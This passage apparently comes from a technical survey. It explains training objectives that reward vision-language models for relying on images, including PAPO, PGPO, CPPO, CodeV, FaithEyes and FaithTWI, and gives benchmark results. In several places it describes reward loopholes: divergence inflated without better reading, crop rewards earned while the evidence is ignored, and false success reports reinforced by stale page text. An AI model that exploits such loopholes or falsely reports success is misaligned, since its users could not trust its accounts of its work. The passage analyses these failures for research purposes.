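The coordinate scenes teach a model to use the image because guessing fails, but they have to be specially built. Other researchers keep ordinary training questions and change the objective, the quantity maximized in training. They train the model so that, when the image should matter, its output for the real image differs from its output for a damaged or missing one.

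### Measuring the difference an image makes

Suppose a model has to say whether a save worked. With the real screenshot, it gives "failed" a probability of 0.9 and "saved" 0.1. With a screenshot that hides the notice, it falls back on what usually happens and gives "failed" 0.1 and "saved" 0.9. The KL divergence measures how far apart these two distributions are:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = ∑ᵢ *pᵢ* ln( *pᵢ* / *qᵢ* )

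*pᵢ* is the probability of option *i* with the real image, and *qᵢ* is its probability with the damaged one. The example gives 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. A model that ignores the screenshot gives the same probabilities for both images, so its divergence is zero.

A large divergence doesn't prove that the model reads well. If the notice really said "File saved", the model's answer to the real screenshot would be wrong, but the divergence would still be 1.76. The model can also raise the divergence without reading any better. If it lowers the probability of "failed" from 0.1 to 0.01 when the notice is hidden, the divergence rises to 3.82, while its answer to the real screenshot stays the same.

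### Rewarding sensitivity to the image

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, added this divergence to GRPO. They had examined 200 wrong answers from a GRPO-trained model and attributed 67% of them to misread images. Their method, PAPO, hides a random 60% of the image's patches and compares how probable the model's own answer is with the full and the masked image:

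*J*_PAPO = *J*_GRPO + γ KL(π ‖ π_mask) − η₁ *H*(π) − η₂ *H*(π_mask)

*J*_GRPO is the ordinary objective, which still rewards correct answers. The distributions π and π_mask are the model's outputs with the full and the masked image, and γ sets the weight of the divergence. The last two terms are a safeguard that penalizes entropy, *H*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options. The coefficients η₁ and η₂ set the size of the penalty.

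PAPO raised average accuracy from 47.9% to 49.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 58.8% to 61.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The abstract also gives a relative gain of 17.5%, but that comes from a comparison with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, in a run that collapsed during training.

Much of the larger model's gain came from one counting benchmark, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. Without that benchmark, the average gain falls from 2.9 points to 1.3. Counting requires looking at the image, so this result supports the method, but the benefit is narrower than the average suggests. The researchers classified errors again after training and found 30.5% fewer perception errors.

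NoisyRollout is a simpler method that keeps the training objective unchanged and adds answers the model generated for mildly distorted images. It raised the smaller model's average to 50.6%, slightly above PAPO's, although scores fell on four of the nine measures. Combining the two methods raised the average to 51.9%.

Since the divergence has no upper limit, training can keep increasing it at the expense of everything else. When Wang and colleagues doubled γ from 0.02 to 0.04, the smaller model's average fell to 34.4%. A larger model that collapsed this way wrote words unrelated to the question. Entropy rose for both the full and the masked image during the collapse, so the safeguard penalizes both. The safeguard kept the larger model stable at a γ of 0.02 but not at 0.04.

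The safeguard prevents gibberish but leaves the loophole in the Save example open. If a model becomes more certain of its guess about the hidden notice, the divergence rises and the entropy falls, so both terms improve the model's score. Only the reward for correct answers then encourages the model to read the real notice correctly.

### Choosing which words should depend on the image

PAPO applies its extra term to every word, but many words in a good answer don't need the image. A model can write that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees without seeing the triangle. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, therefore measure the dependence of each token separately:

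*Sₜ* = KL( π(· | *q*, *I*, *o*_<t) ‖ π(· | *q*, *o*_<t) )

This is the divergence between the model's predictions for token *t* with and without the image *I*, given the question *q* and the words already written, *o*_<t. The researchers compress these values with a logarithm and rescale them within each answer to a score *dₜ* between 0 and 1. The score determines a weight:

*wₜ* = *dₜ* / 0.4, if *dₜ* < 0.4

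*wₜ* = 1 + 2(*dₜ* − 0.4) / 0.6, if *dₜ* ≥ 0.4

A token with a score of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.25, and one with a score of 0.7 gets a weight of 2. The method rescales the weights to average one, then multiplies each token's GRPO advantage by its weight. The second token therefore gets eight times as much credit for a correct answer, or blame for a wrong one, as the first.

Perception-Grounded Policy Optimization (PGPO) doesn't reward dependence itself, so the model gains nothing directly from giving stranger answers when the image is missing. But if a model writes "the file is saved" out of habit, those words barely depend on the screenshot, so the penalty for the wrong report may fall mostly on other words. This is plausible because, in the researchers' measurements, objects that a model had invented in image captions showed lower dependence than real ones. Correct answers would still reinforce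 the words that came from reading the notice.

Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *CPPO*, contrast two kinds of edit. One removes information by hiding 80% of the patches or keeping only 30% of the image. The other preserves it with mild changes, such as a slight blur or rotation. The output should change after the first kind of edit and stay the same after the second. Training tries to reduce this loss:

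*L* = ln( 1 + exp( (KL⁺ − KL⁻) / 0.1 ) )

KL⁺ is the divergence between the outputs for the original image and the mildly edited one, and KL⁻ is the divergence between the outputs for the original and the image that lost information. If KL⁺ is zero, the loss is below 0.01 by the time KL⁻ reaches 0.5. Raising KL⁻ from 1.76 to 3.82 would therefore barely lower the loss, which largely removes the incentive to keep raising KL⁻ that PAPO leaves in place.

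CPPO applies this loss only to the tokens whose entropy rises most when the image loses information, and only in answers that score above their group's average. Both restrictions improved results in a test on a small geometry training set. Plain GRPO scored 34.7%, and applying the loss to every token raised this only to 35.0%. Selecting the tokens raised it to 36.6%, and also leaving out the weaker answers raised it to 38.6%, so sensitivity to the image helped most when the model had also answered correctly.

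The edits worked as intended on average. An untrained model's accuracy fell from 42.1% to about 41% with the mild edits and to about 27% with the others. But the software chooses edits without checking the question, so it may change a color that the question asks about.

| Method | 3-billion model, GRPO and new method | 7-billion model, GRPO and new method |
|---|---|---|
| PAPO | 47.9% and 49.9% | 58.8% and 61.7% |
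| PGPO | 43.8% and 46.0% | 50.9% and 54.7% |
| CPPO | 37.8% and 40.0% | 46.7% and 48.2% |

Each study used its own set of benchmarks, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. PGPO also builds on DAPO, which scored 52.7% with the larger model, so about half of PGPO's 3.8-point gain at that size comes from the change of base method. The 18.7% gain in PGPO's abstract is measured against models without any reinforcement learning.

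Extra computation doesn't explain these gains. PGPO takes about 10% longer to train than DAPO, and giving DAPO the same extra time barely helped. CPPO takes 39% longer than GRPO, but on four benchmarks it scored one point higher than GRPO trained for twice as long.

The benefit of PAPO is less certain. On Rezaei and colleagues' benchmarks, it beat GRPO by only 0.3 points for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger one. But in the PGPO study, PAPO beat both GRPO and DAPO at both model sizes.

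### Whether the models use images better

Higher scores could come from better reasoning rather than greater reliance on the image, as they did in the experiments with gray canvases. PGPO provides the most direct evidence that reliance on the image changed. During PGPO training, the average divergence between outputs with and without the image rose steadily, while under DAPO it leveled off. Because PGPO doesn't reward this divergence directly, the rise is more informative than a similar rise under PAPO would be.

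Even so, the divergence should stay small when a notice is too blurred to outweigh the prior. An objective that always favors a larger divergence could make the model overconfident about poor images. Wang and colleagues checked for an extreme form of this overconfidence by adding random-noise images to text-only questions. PAPO did at least as well as the ordinary methods, so the model hadn't learned to follow meaningless images. But a blurred notice is a harder test, because it can look like a particular wrong message.

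The benchmarks behind these gains are mostly math and logic problems, where the image seldom contradicts a strong expectation. Four-striped logos or edited page labels would test such conflicts more directly.

Masking is also a crude test when the image is a screenshot, because it hides the layout along with the notice. A large divergence may only show that the model needed to know which program was open. The experiments that removed agents' screenshots had the same problem.

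### Rewarding crops that show the evidence

For agents that crop images, a developer can reward the crop as well as the answer. CodeV does this with Tool-Aware Policy Optimization, in which each run's reward has two parts:

*R* = λₐ *r*_answer + λₜ *r*_tool

A separate model receives only the question and a crop and judges whether the crop shows anything useful for answering. The average of these judgments is *r*_tool. Obvious misuse, such as repeating a pointless crop, lowers it. The weight λₜ is smaller than λₐ, so correctness still matters most.

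When rewarded only for accuracy, the model increasingly answered without using tools. The full reward raised average accuracy from 67.5% to 69.7% on perception tasks and from 51.2% to 54.2% on reasoning tasks. The gain in relevant crops was smaller for larger images. On HRBench-8K, CodeV produced both a correct answer and a relevant crop on 13.3% of questions, compared with 6.7% for DeepEyes.

The judge never checks whether the model used the crop, so a run can earn the full tool reward while ignoring the evidence. When Hou and colleagues altered the crops, CodeV's written reasoning changed in 79% to 90% of cases, though its final answers rarely did. DeepEyes's reasoning changed in only 3% to 6%. They conclude that CodeV relies on its crops. But CodeV also usually reported that targets were not visible in crops that showed them, so its reasoning was sensitive to the crop and still wrong about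 what it contained.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FaithEyes*, also give the judgment to the model while it works. A second copy of the model looks at each crop and writes whether it helps and why. If the crop doesn't help, the software drops it and returns only the explanation, so the agent can try elsewhere. The same judgments set the tool reward:

*r*_tool = 1 − ( *n*_failed + *n*_unhelpful ) / *n*_calls

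If one of four calls fails and another shows the wrong region, the reward is 0.5. The agent gets this reward even when its final answer is wrong, so a good crop can earn credit despite a later reasoning mistake. When the researchers gave this reward only for correct answers, up to 18% of the agent's code failed to run, and the agent eventually stopped using tools.

They also tested the written judgment and the reward separately. The middle column of this table covers runs that used crops and ended in a correct answer. It includes crops the model judged unhelpful, so filtering can't inflate the figures.

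| Training | Runs with a helpful crop, HR-Bench 8K | Average perception accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.6% | 76.1% |
| Written judgment only | 9.8% | 78.1% |
| Reward only | 15.7% | 77.8% |
| Both | 53.1% | 79.4% |

The combination helped far more than the separate gains would suggest. An agent may not detect that its crop missed if it has no judgment to act on, and training does less to encourage good crops without the reward.

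A model that grades its own crops might learn to approve all of them, but this doesn't seem to have been a serious problem. A much larger outside model supplied the figures in the table, and using that model as the judge during training raised the share of helpful crops only to 56.2%.

These figures measure whether a crop shows the target, not whether the answer depended on the crop. The written judgment also adds text alongside the image, and if that text is wrong, the agent may follow it instead of the image.

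### Choosing questions that need the crop

Zhao and colleagues trace unfaithful cropping to the training questions. When they repeated DeepEyes' training, the model's accuracy on V\* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while the rate at which it claimed to see the target in crops that lacked it rose from 51.7% to 100%. As the model needed its crops less, training put less pressure on it to describe them correctly.

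Their method, FaithTWI, keeps only questions on which a correct crop still helps the current model:

*A*(full image and crop) − *A*(full image) ≥ δ

*A* is the model's accuracy over several attempts, and δ is the smallest acceptable gain. Suppose the model answers a question correctly in 3 of 8 attempts from the full image and in 7 of 8 with the right crop added. The gain is 0.5, so the question is useful. If the model later reaches 7 of 8 without the crop, the gain disappears and the method drops the question.

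A bonus for answering correctly without tools discourages needless crops. Without the selection rule, however, tool use fell below 1% by the 24th training step, so using the bonus alone would be risky.

The resulting model correctly recognized whether a crop contained the target 94.5% of the time, compared with 55.2% for CodeV. Cropping also raised its HR-Bench 8K score by 5.8 points, from 71.5% to 77.3%, while CodeV gained 1.1 points.

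The selection rule doesn't deserve most of the credit for recognizing crops:

| Training | Missed a visible target | Claimed to see an absent target | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.7% | 2.2% | 94.5% |
| No selection or bonus | 8.9% | 7.4% | 91.9% |
| No imitation stage | 0.0% | 96.3% | 51.9% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 1,000 written examples, some of which showed how to recover when a crop missed its target. Without these examples, it claimed to see almost everything. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the right data can teach faithfulness without direct supervision of the reasoning, but these examples are a form of direct supervision. Selection and the bonus contributed more to accuracy, which fell to 71.9% on HR-Bench 8K without them.

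The training data also included pictures in which the researchers had hidden the evidence needed to answer the question, so the correct response was that it had no answer. To keep the model from relying on traces of editing, they made similar edits to irrelevant parts of other pictures. Removing the unanswerable questions from training lowered the score on HaloQuest, a test of visual hallucination, from 70.7% to 31.7%. The result is promising for agents, which also need to notice when an expected confirmation is missing.

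### From pictures to software

All of these methods used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and their main tests were questions about fixed images. Rezaei and colleagues designed CPPO with agents in mind and expect it to reduce actions based on invented details, but they left tests with web and computer-use agents to future work.

In *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) train an agent to judge web search results, which is closer to ordinary tool use. They first examined an earlier search agent, MMSearch-R1, and found that nearly 45% of its search results were irrelevant. Even when a suitable search returned relevant evidence, the agent answered wrongly more than 28% of the time.

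Their agent marks each result as useful or not. During training, GPT-5 is given the correct answer and labels the same results, and the agent gets a higher reward when its marks match those labels. After training, the agent judges results without GPT-5. The reward multiplies this agreement by the correctness of the final answer, so accurate marks earn nothing if the answer is wrong. FaithEyes gives partial credit in that case, which may suit long tasks better.

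In software, some rewards are easy to check. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, lists a web address the agent has reached, an expected change in the DOM and a confirmed database transaction as possible evidence of success. Some of these checks protect against false beliefs better than others. If a save fails but the page's code still contains "All changes saved", checking the saved file would expose a false report of success, while a reward based on the code would reinforce the report and train the agent to trust the same outdated text.

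Training on pairs of screens that differ only in the notice would avoid the problem with masking, because the layout would stay the same. The agent should click Save before it sees either screen, so that training also covers the false belief its own action can create. Estimate-Verify-Update training addresses this kind of belief, but only in text-based tasks.
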